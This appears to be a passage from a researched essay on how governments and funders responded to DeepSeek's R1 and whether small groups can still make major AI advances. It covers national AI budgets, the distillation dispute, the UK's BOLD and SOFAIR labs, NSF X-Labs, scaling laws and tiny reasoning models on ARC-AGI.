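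Because the method was public, some critical follow-up work also appeared quickly. Researchers at Tsinghua reported in April 2025 that models trained this way solved few problems that the original model couldn't also solve given enough attempts, so the training may mostly have made existing abilities more reliable. In May, *Spurious Rewards*, led by researchers at the University of Washington, showed that one popular small model gained 21 percentage points on a mathematics test after training in which its answers were scored at random, compared with 29 points when they were scored correctly. Many of the cheap replications had used models from that family, so they were weaker evidence for the method than they had seemed.

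It's harder to say how much of the change was due to DeepSeek. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, had described reinforcement learning with checkable answers in November 2024, and the Chinese company Moonshot published a similar method on the same day as R1. Without DeepSeek, other researchers would probably have adopted the idea within months. DeepSeek seems to have sped up its adoption and made its own version the usual starting point.

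Rival companies also changed course. Sam Altman admitted at the end of January 2025 that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August the company released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Baidu, which had defended keeping models private, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family in June. Moonshot built its next large model on an architecture very similar to V3's. Companies and researchers did redirect effort, but within the mainstream. They were still training large neural networks on large amounts of text, and reinforcement learning worked best on models that had already undergone expensive training.

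### The United States

President Trump announced Stargate on 21 January 2025, the day after R1 came out. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX said they would spend up to $500 billion over four years on data centres in the United States, to secure American leadership in AI and create jobs. R1 can't explain the project, because builders had been working on its first site, in Abilene, Texas, since 2024. The money was also not public. On 27 January Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, but he announced no spending in response.

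The effect was clearer in the administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. Its section on open models argues that they could become global standards in business and research, so America needs leading ones "founded on American values". The plan recommends making it easier for start-ups and academics to rent computing power and continuing the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), but it has no budget of its own.

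The evidence is mixed on the first of the three tests, whether the government had already planned this. The Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models in July 2024, so official sympathy for them predated R1. But the department had been considering whether open models were too dangerous to allow. A year later, the government was worried that other countries would build on Chinese models, a concern that is hard to imagine without DeepSeek.

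Three weeks after the plan, on 14 August, the National Science Foundation gave Ai2 $75 million to build open models for scientists, and Nvidia added $77 million in money and equipment. NSF presented the award as carrying out the plan. But the NSF research infrastructure programme that funded it normally takes well over a year to choose a project, so Ai2 had probably applied before R1. Ai2 had also been publishing models with their training data and code since early 2024. The award still supported the open approach, and a fairly small group that already believed in it. NSF's share, about $15 million a year for five years, is tiny compared with what American companies spend on data centres.

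### China

China set up a national AI investment fund of 60.06 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion, in the same month that DeepSeek released R1. Officials had approved the fund on 17 January, before R1's release, according to The Standard's *China unveils AI driven investment firm*. Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) reported on it the day R1 came out. V3 had been public only since late December, and three weeks is too short to design such a fund. Accounts published later in the spring could therefore mislead readers into thinking that DeepSeek's success had prompted it. The government's stated aim was to speed up investment in AI infrastructure and advanced technology, according to Ma and Tan (2025), in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*. An official quoted in The Star's *New AI fund in China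 to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025) said the fund would invest in early-stage projects.

The next announcement is more plausibly a response to R1. On 6 March 2025, the head of China's planning agency said that a new state fund would guide $138 billion over 20 years into advanced technology, including AI. Nover, in *China announces a state-backed AI fund*, points out that this came less than two months after R1. The money was to come from local governments and private firms. At about $7 billion a year for all the technologies it covered, the fund was small by Chinese standards. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* reports that, before R1, government venture funds had invested $912 billion over a decade, 23% of it in firms connected with AI. That is about $21 billion a year for those firms.

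DeepSeek may have influenced the government's attitude more than its budget. The authorities had spent the early 2020s disciplining technology companies, but in February 2025 Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Liang. Kenton Thibaut, a China researcher at the Atlantic Council, said DeepSeek had persuaded policy makers to push hard on technology at once. Thibaut's examples, listed in Nover's *How DeepSeek changed China's AI ambitions*, are more state-backed lending, the new fund, and permission for unprofitable firms to sell shares to the public. These measures help technology companies in general and don't specifically favour DeepSeek's methods.

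The state eventually invested in DeepSeek itself, but its first stake was small. In June 2026 the company took outside money for the first time, raising about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion. Many people had expected the state's chip fund to lead the round, but Liang put in around 20 billion yuan himself (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). The national AI fund, which the chip fund partly controls, took 0.28% of the company (Eastmoney, 2026, *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股*). At that valuation the stake was worth roughly 1.1 billion yuan, or 2% of the AI fund.

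A second round of nearly $16 billion followed in October. The investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Company records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* list two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom. So the Chinese state did fund the group that made the advance, but 17 months or more after R1, when its value was no longer in doubt and private investors were eager to invest.

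### India, South Korea and the European Union

India responded quickly to DeepSeek. On 30 January 2025 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, invited proposals for Indian foundation models suited to the country's languages and culture, and said that one could be ready within ten months. He noted that DeepSeek had trained its model on about 2,000 chips, whereas India's programme would have well over 10,000. The money came from the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet had approved in March 2024 with 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The mission already included plans for Indian models, so DeepSeek seems to have changed the timetable and the government's confidence, but not the total budget.

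In April India chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, and gave it the use of 4,096 advanced Nvidia chips for six months. In February 2026 the company presented two mixture-of-experts models of its own. Public support had therefore reached a small group using an efficient design. This is close to what the strong version of Goertzel's claim predicts, except that the support went to a different small group in a different country.

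South Koreans spoke of a "DeepSeek shock", as they had of an AlphaGo shock. In February 2025 the acting president, Choi Sang-mok, promised to obtain 10,000 advanced chips within the year, saying that competition in AI was becoming a contest between countries. Parliament provided about 1.46 trillion won (roughly $1 billion) for them in a supplementary budget in May. The government had been planning a national computing centre since 2024, but the supplementary budget provided new money sooner than those plans had required.

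In August the Korean government chose five teams, most of them large companies, to build national models and encouraged them to release the results openly. The teams included Naver, SK Telecom and LG. Korea's main response to DeepSeek was to buy hardware, even though it had been impressed by what 150 people had done with restricted hardware.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. She hoped to raise €200 billion for AI, mostly from companies. Of this, €20 billion was for "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, where European scientists and companies could train very large models. The Commission had already selected its first seven "AI factories", smaller centres of the same kind, in December 2024, and von der Leyen had been promising a shared European research effort on AI since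 the previous summer. The Commission said its own first contributions would come from existing programmes, so InvestAI could count as redirecting public funding, though towards more computing.

The EU also began funding OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European organisations that would build open models for the continent's languages. The partners had applied for the money in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, but newspapers called the project Europe's answer to DeepSeek because it was announced on 3 February, two weeks after the release. Its total budget was €37.4 million, about 0.2% of the sum planned for gigafactories.

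| Government | Decision | Sum | Planned before R1? | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | NSF award, August 2025 | $75 million | Probably | Open models |
| China | AI fund, January 2025 | 60 billion yuan | Yes | AI firms and infrastructure |
| China | Venture fund, March 2025 | $138 billion over 20 years | Unclear | Several technologies |
| India | Call for models, January 2025 | Part of 103.7 billion rupees | Mostly | National models |
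| South Korea | Chips, February–May 2025 | 1.46 trillion won | In part | Computing |
| European Union | InvestAI, February 2025 | €20 billion for gigafactories | In part | Computing |

### The dispute over copying

Governments' conclusions from R1 depend partly on whether DeepSeek kept its costs low through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently, because another developer has already paid for that work. Within days of R1's release, OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. If that was why R1 was cheap, a government that funded a similar team without access to a stronger model would get much less for its money.

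DeepSeek's researchers told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They conceded that the web text used to train V3 would have included some AI-generated writing. Sun found the denial as convincing as any in a published paper. Tunstall couldn't be completely sure, but thought that other laboratories' replications showed the method was good enough without copying. This is fairly strong evidence about the reasoning stage, but weaker evidence about V3, which accounted for 95% of the reported training cost.

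The accusations have since grown. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models, though it attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. It is one, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. One American official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, though the government has an obvious interest in an explanation that gives Chinese engineers little credit. Two people who knew the Chinese developers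 called distillation one factor among several. These claims concern later models more than R1.

Meanwhile, American companies have adopted the Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on this trend, citing Airbnb and DoorDash among their examples. They found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt. The chairs want to keep the Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative. Their proposal is the most direct argument yet for spending American public money on the kind of model that DeepSeek made popular, but it is still only a recommendation. Twenty-two months after R1, the NSF award remained the best-known federal grant for such models.

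### Open models or more computing?

One interpretation of these decisions is that DeepSeek showed clever people could do without enormous budgets, and that money began to move towards open and efficient models. An opinion article in ANU Reporter, the Australian National University's magazine, took this view and urged Australia to fund more home-grown research. It likened DeepSeek to a better-funded university group, but that comparison understates DeepSeek's resources, which included 50,000 chips.

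On the other reading, R1 made the existing approach look like a better investment. Patel and colleagues argued at the time that cheaper AI would increase demand for chips, and noted that the rental price of Nvidia's H100 was already rising. If a new method cuts the computation for a task by 90%, but people then use it twenty times as much, total computation doubles. A company that can train a model for a tenth of the cost may also prefer to spend the same amount as before on training a much better one.

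The public spending fits the second reading much better. South Korea and the EU put most of their money into computing, and the Chinese funds were open to almost any kind of AI company. The clearest support for open or efficient models came from NSF, OpenEuroLLM and India's grant of chips to Sarvam, but each of these was small, probably planned before R1, or both. National rivalry explains more of the spending. A government that saw a Chinese company catch up with OpenAI could conclude that its own country might do the same, and its officials already had plans for computing.

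The first reading is stronger on research, where methods changed quickly and several companies gave something up by becoming more open. But a company can also release open weights for a model that it trained at enormous expense. Efficiency helps those with the most chips at least as much as it helps a small group, so governments that responded to R1 with data centres weren't necessarily misunderstanding it.

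DeepSeek itself is also expanding its computing power. This was the main priority for the money it raised in October 2026, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), and the company is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. An analyst quoted in the article believed that DeepSeek's models in training had already passed 2 trillion parameters, three times the size of V3, and expected leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion in 2027.

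## Do governments fund unconventional AI research before it succeeds?

Governments responded to R1 mainly by buying more computing power, but a few were also starting to pay for research that departs from the frontier labs' methods. If such programmes are big enough and open to small groups, an unconventional approach could win public money without first producing a surprise success like R1.

### Britain's SOFAIR and BOLD laboratories

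In March 2026 the UK offered up to £40 million over six years for a single laboratory that would rethink how AI is built instead of simply scaling up existing systems, according to the government's *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, ran the competition, and on 23 June it chose two winners and raised the total to as much as £60 million. University College London (UCL) leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), which will design open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), which will look for new ways for AI to learn.

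BOLD's plans depart furthest from the mainstream. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) lists training "beyond backpropagation" as one of three areas of work, alongside AI that learns with people and robots that learn from limited data. Backpropagation uses a lot of memory because the computer must keep each layer's intermediate results until it has worked backwards through the whole network. A simple alternative is to change all the weights slightly at random, run the network again, and keep the change if the error falls. The computer can then discard each layer's results as it goes. But a random change is a poor guide to the best one:

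typical improvement per step ≈ (best possible improvement) ÷ √(number of weights)

In a network with a million weights, a random step typically changes the error by about a thousandth as much as the best step of the same size. Researchers who want to replace backpropagation must get around this problem, which helps explain why companies with a working method have mostly not worked on it.

Jakob Foerster, BOLD's director and a successful applicant for the funding, gave the best-known reason for the investment, which was that Britain couldn't win simply by outspending the largest technology companies on data and computing. In its original call for bids, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, UKRI argued that current systems have structural limitations that scaling alone will not overcome, and that public money should go to areas that commercial labs avoid as too risky or too early-stage. Ministers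 also wanted cheaper AI and less dependence on foreign suppliers.

Officials don't credit a small group's result in any of these announcements. DeepSeek may have had some influence, since both laboratories want AI to be open and efficient. That nobody cites it is slight evidence against this, though a British minister might not want to credit a Chinese company. The quality of the bids was apparently the reason for the extra £20 million, since UKRI attributed the increase to the opportunity it had identified through the programme.

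Most of the money is still conditional. Each laboratory starts with up to £6 million for 18 months of research and £1.9 million for training doctoral students, or about £8 million in total. The remaining £44 million or so depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. In the original call, UKRI aimed to confirm the outcome by the start of February 2027, so in early December the laboratories probably didn't know whether they would get the rest.

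Even the full £60 million is modest. It averages £10 million a year over six years. The UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* gives the budget for UKRI's whole AI strategy as £1.6 billion over four years, or about £400 million a year. The AI Security Institute received more in 2025/26 than the two laboratories can get in six years. Funding two laboratories instead of one also reduced what each could expect, from £40 million to an average of £30 million.

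The computing power is more generous. When UKRI was planning a single laboratory, it offered 3 million chip-hours for the first 18 months, enough to run about 230 chips continuously. DeepSeek used slightly fewer chip-hours for V3's final training run, although chips differ. India gave Sarvam about six times as many chip-hours as UKRI offered, over six months. BOLD can also expect help from its partners Nvidia and AMD, both chip makers, according to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches*.

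A small independent group would have struggled to win this competition. UKRI required a considerable record of world-leading AI research and at least one member that could award degrees, and it excluded applicants based solely in industry. A British equivalent of Hinton's group in 2012 might have qualified, but volunteers like those at EleutherAI would have needed a university to host them. BOLD combines five well-known research groups from Oxford, UCL and Imperial College London.

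Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, chaired the review panel. She is well placed to recognise a weak proposal, but it is odd for a frontier lab executive to lead the search for alternatives to what frontier labs do. The panel still chose a proposal to replace the standard training method.

### How Tech Labs became X-Labs

The American programme closest to Goertzel's hopes came out of a think-tank proposal. In August 2025 Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress in Washington, called for 25 independent research organisations, or "X-Labs", to use AI in science. The institute's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* argues that ordinary grants are too small and too rigid for this work. The main NIH grant typically gives one lead scientist around $600,000 a year for three to five years to carry out a project specified in advance. An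 X-Lab would employ engineers and scientists full time and let them change direction.

Watney's examples of success were AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and two other scientific models. They came from Google DeepMind, Google and the Arc Institute, a research centre with rich donors. His argument is almost the reverse of Goertzel's. He thinks the government should create more teams with plenty of money and freedom, because teams that already had both produced these breakthroughs. But he also proposed planning grants of $1–3 million for new groups and, to make room for newcomers, a rule that no more than 70% of X-Labs could have their funding renewed.

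NSF took up the idea within months.

| Date | Step | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Watney proposes 25 X-Labs | $10–50 million a year each, for seven years |
| December 2025 | NSF asks for comments on "Tech Labs" | $10–50 million a year each, for at least four years |
| May 2026 | NSF launches the programme as X-Labs | $1.5 billion over ten years |
| September 2026 | NSF invites proposals on AI for physical systems | Part of the $1.5 billion |
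| December 2026 | NSF announces its first seven selections | Up to $1.5 million each at first |

*NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams* (Zhang, 2025) describes Watney's proposal alongside the Tech Labs plan. NSF credits the plan's design to think tanks and experts on how science works, not to any small group's result. Its call for proposals lists the internet, AI models that predict protein structures and several other inventions, but only as examples of the kind of technology NSF wants. The plan's origins closely resemble Kingdon's account of policy, in which specialists prepare a solution and wait for officials to need one.

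An essay from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, describes a larger role for small groups. Its writer had proposed "focused research organisations", temporary non-profit teams that each build one tool or dataset, and found that federal agencies weren't ready to try them. A non-profit called Convergent Research then launched ten with hundreds of millions of dollars from donors. According to the essay, X-Labs build on what those teams showed was possible. If so, independent groups influenced a government programme, but by demonstrating a way to organise research, and only after donors had spent far more than Goertzel ever asked for.

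The $1.5 billion averages $150 million a year, enough for between three and fifteen full-size X-Labs at a time. Watney's 25 would have cost at least $1.75 billion over seven years. rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, a version of the proposal with 20 laboratories, would have paid for them by reallocating the budgets of NSF, the NIH and the Energy Department. NSF may end up doing something similar. R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund generational breakthrough* reported that NSF launched the programme while facing a proposed cut of more than half its budget. If a cut even close to that size goes through, X-Labs will have displaced other research.

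### Who has won so far

On 7 December 2026 NSF said it intended to fund seven teams, all working on scientific instruments. Convergent Research's Theia Labs wants to map individual molecules of protein and sugar inside tissue. A team at MIT, working with the hospital group Mass General Brigham, wants to build microscopes that use AI to read the molecular state of cells from light. Convergent Research had helped to prove the model and then received money from it, so it was not displaced. But neither MIT nor Convergent Research, a non-profit with ten research teams, is a small independent group in Goertzel's sense.

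NSF can choose a team at a large university because it doesn't expect the team to be independent until later. An existing institution can host the team during the first phase, which lasts 9 to 12 months and pays for planning. To get the larger awards, a team should be able to spend money, hire people, change its research direction and license its inventions without a parent institution's approval. NSF originally called this list a test. In June it changed the word to "assessment" and explained that the conditions weren't strict rules, according to R&D World's *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. A university could therefore keep more control than the first version implied. The change may also help a small group that needs a university's laboratory but would otherwise run its own affairs.

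In September NSF invited proposals on a separate topic, "Artificial Intelligence for Physical Systems". It has since renamed the topic "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems", in line with the Trump administration's new term for AI. It has not chosen any teams. NSF selected the instruments teams almost seven months after the first call for proposals. At that pace, the AI teams would hear in about April 2027, and none would get a full-size award before 2028.

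X-Labs is much more open than the British competition, because any responsible American organisation can apply. NSF won't fund technologies that already attract substantial investment from industry or venture capital. This rule keeps NSF from subsidising another large language model and protects approaches that investors ignore. But if a small group's demonstration were striking enough to be a Sputnik moment, it would probably bring in investors within weeks, as AlexNet did, and the group's technology might then no longer qualify.

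### ARIA and SPRIND

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which follows the DARPA model, supports unconventional AI hardware. Its programme directors choose the problems and the teams. The £42 million Scaling Compute programme, under Suraj Bramhavar, aims to make AI hardware about 1,000 times cheaper. ARIA started it in 2024 because AI hardware was becoming more expensive. DeepSeek's R1 came out later, so it can't have been the motive.

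Much of the energy an AI chip uses goes into moving weights between its memory and its processor. One way to avoid this is to multiply where the weights are stored. The hardware represents each input as a voltage and each weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through a component. The current through the component is then

current = voltage × conductance

and when several components share a wire, their currents add up. The circuit can therefore do much of a neural network's work without moving the weights at all. Electrical noise and small differences between components make the answers less exact, and converting between currents and digital numbers uses up some of the saving. A university group or start-up can test a small circuit of this kind for far less than it costs to train a leading model, although manufacturing a competitive chip is another matter.

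SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, runs competitions in which it usually pays several teams to pursue the same goal and drops the weaker ones after each stage. Its Next Frontier AI competition does this with teams that want to work on frontier AI in Europe. Staged funding suits a small group because the agency can make a first payment without much confidence that the group will win. Goertzel couldn't get that confidence from donors in 2010. The later stages are harder because the agency must decide what counts as progress, and it would probably drop slow approaches early.

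With programmes like these, an unusual idea depends less on a surprising result to get its first serious test. But the programmes are much too small to help it compete with the frontier labs after that. ARIA's entire programme costs about a tenth of what DeepSeek probably spent on chips, and the British laboratories can expect £30 million each over six years. A group that succeeded with this public money would still need a striking result to attract the next hundred million.

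### The Genesis Mission

The largest American programme of the period, the Genesis Mission, funds a different sort of AI work, applying AI to scientific research. The White House announced it in November 2025, without a budget, as a way to strengthen American dominance in AI. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that agencies would spend $5 billion on it. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, while federal research funding overall was set to fall in 2027. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December.

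When total research spending shrinks, budget growth can't be the source of new money for AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government cuts research spending from 100 to 95 but raises AI spending from 5 to 8. Spending on other fields falls by 8, from 95 to 87, while the total falls by only 5, so 3 has moved to AI. The real amount is uncertain because some of the $5 billion may be existing work under a new name, as some of the oncogene grants probably were. Still, this is stronger evidence of redirection towards AI than most of the spending that followed R1.

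The mission does not redirect funding towards small groups or new approaches to AI. The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, leads it and chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, a success rate of under 6% (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). According to MIT, which won several of the awards, teams must draw on universities, industry or the national laboratories. A small independent group would therefore probably need an established partner. The projects use AI as a tool for other sciences, and a physicist who wins an award has little reason to try an unproven kind of AI when an established one will work, so the mission may strengthen mainstream approaches. Kratsios said that the goal was to build the world's leading "AI for science ecosystem", and he did not attribute the spending to any small group's result.

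Kratsios has also argued for changes that might suit outsiders better. On the day of the announcement, he released a report urging the government to fund individual scientists and AI-ready systems rather than universities. He also defended a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which proposals to fund, arguing that fewer applicants were attempting groundbreaking work. Thousands of scientists opposed the rule. Reviewers seem to mark down novel proposals, as the experiment at the American medical school found, so taking the decision away from them could help unusual approaches. But small groups could still be at a disadvantage, because they would need to impress an appointee, and large companies and universities employ people to do that.

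## Can a small group still make a major AI advance?

Britain's new laboratories can succeed only if small teams can still find something the frontier labs have missed. The main reason to doubt that they can is the cost of training a leading model.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions of dollars and predicted that it would soon pass $1 billion. It also estimated that frontier companies' spending on computing had tripled every year. Companies rarely publish these costs, so any figure for 2026 is a guess. If a model cost $300 million in 2024 and costs rose at the same rate, its 2026 equivalent would cost about $2.7 billion.

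The training compute of leading models roughly quadrupled every year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as it did the year before. At these rates, a group with a constant budget could multiply its computing by 3.7 over five years, while the leading companies could multiply theirs by about 1,000.

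A budget of $100,000 buys 50,000 chip-hours at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed. That is less than 2% of what V3's final training run used, and roughly enough to repeat the training of EleutherAI's largest model from 2022.

### Why compute matters so much

Developers pay these sums because more computation has reliably produced better models, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. It also lets them test more ideas. The relationship between compute and performance is regular enough to write as a formula, called a scaling law. A language model's error measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Some error is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and the rest shrinks slowly as training compute grows:

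avoidable error ∝ 1 ÷ (training compute)^0.093

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated the exponent from small models they trained for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Other studies have found somewhat different values. With this exponent, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the avoidable error, and halving that error takes about 1,700 times the compute. A group with a thousandth of a company's compute would have nearly twice the avoidable error if both used the same methods. To catch up, the group would need a method about a thousand times as efficient.

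### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known historical argument for relying on computation. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use increasing computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge of a problem.

His explanation is that researchers work as if their computing power were fixed. Under that assumption, the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task, and this helps at first. But computing becomes much cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical project. A simpler method based on search or learning then overtakes the hand-built one, whose complexity makes it harder to scale.

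Sutton's examples include the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of moves. Its win dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to program an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later relied even less on human knowledge.

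Sutton's argument weighs against designs like OpenCog, whose separate parts for knowledge and reasoning reflect ideas about how thinking works. It weighs less against small groups in general, because somebody still has to invent the methods that scale. Hinton's group did much of that work on two graphics cards. Sutton also selected historical cases that support his argument, and he concedes that modern vision networks still have some built-in knowledge, such as convolution.

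His argument depends on computing getting cheaper, which by itself would help everyone. The leading companies have an advantage because they have increased their spending much faster than prices have fallen.

### Where better algorithms come from

Better algorithms could make up for a lack of chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If that gain were the same at every scale, a small group would benefit as much as a large company. The paper's main calculation assumed the gain was the same at every scale, because changes in the scaling exponents had seemed negligible.

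Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by reversing the improvements in a small modern transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements had each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test still left the total below a factor of 100.

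They then trained transformers of several sizes alongside LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching a fairly high error and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extending this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain. Dividing compute better between parameters and training text multiplies that by 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the study could reconstruct (measured in logarithms, because the gains multiply).

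This creates two difficulties for a small group. It gets much less benefit from other people's algorithms, and it may not recognise a good one of its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method is 20% less efficient than the standard one in a cheap experiment, but that its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. With a million times more compute, it would be

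0.8 × 2⁶ ≈ 51

times as efficient as the standard method. A group that could afford only the cheap experiment would sensibly abandon it. A company could test the method at several sizes and notice the trend.

The transformer's inventors worked at Google, but they could have found its advantage over the LSTM with far less computing than Google had. The advantage was clear even in tiny models, and Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original 2017 paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on eight chips. That would cost about $70 today at the speed and price of DeepSeek's V3 training.

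Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half had needed no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips, which rent for around $11,500 a month at $2 an hour each. A quarter needed almost no computation to check, because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical operations. But Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work to show that an idea holds up in a large model. The compute behind new innovations was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the separate trend in hardware use continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which would rent for $48,000 a day at the same rate.

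The evidence for scale-dependence is also weaker than the precise figures suggest. Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 estimate, points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. He also thinks better training data explains much of the progress.

Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much better data and better model designs had each improved training efficiency by combining designs from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about eight hours on one chip, so a small group can afford to look for improvements of this kind. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less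 for large models, which have room to learn from nearly everything. They also think better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small group can't easily test for.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales but questions the reason. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit huge models because they were building huge models. If so, people who deliberately looked for methods that work with little compute might find more of them than the record suggests, and small groups have good reason to look.

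Small groups can also use whatever larger companies publish. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that smaller developers will eventually catch up as long as some progress is shared across the field. It acknowledges that companies could slow this considerably by keeping their best methods secret.

### The very small reasoning models of 2025

The most striking recent results from small groups came from models thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek's, on the puzzle benchmarks ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the predecessors of ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule.

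*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) described HRM, a network with 27 million parameters. Most of the researchers worked at Sapient Intelligence, a start-up in Singapore. They based the design loosely on the brain, with one part that updates slowly and handles the overall plan and another that updates quickly and handles details. With about 1,000 training examples and no general training on text, HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

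Posts about the model drew more than four million views, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested it within ten weeks. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on hidden puzzles, which the testers considered impressive for a model of that size. The brain-like structure contributed little to that score, since an ordinary transformer of the same size, put through the same procedure, came within about 5 percentage points.

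Most of the benefit came from a loop that feeds the model's answer back in for revision, which the original paper had said little about. Adding one round of revision raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. The model had also trained on the worked examples from the puzzles it would face, though not on their answers. Training on those puzzles alone still gave 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set. Because the model identified each puzzle by a code it had learned in training, it couldn't attempt a new one without further training, which is a serious limitation for anything meant to lead to general intelligence.

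*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) built on these findings. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces HRM's brain-like hierarchy with a single two-layer network, which keeps the question, its current answer and a set of working notes. The network revises the notes six times, then the answer, and goes through up to 16 rounds of improvement. HRM's training had calculated the weights' effect on the error only for the last steps of each round. Calculating it for a full cycle of revision raised TRM's accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 56.5% to 87.4%.

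| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRM, reported scores | 27 million | 40.3% | 5% |
| HRM, tested on hidden puzzles | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University, trains from scratch on each puzzle for about 20 minutes on one gaming graphics card. It looks for the shortest description that reproduces the puzzle's examples, on the theory that a short description is likely to capture the rule.

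Jolicoeur-Martineau was the only author of the TRM paper but worked at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, so she resembles Bednorz and Müller at IBM more than an independent outsider. The paper won the $50,000 first prize for papers in the 2025 ARC contest. Its model also beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, where Gemini had scored 4.9%.

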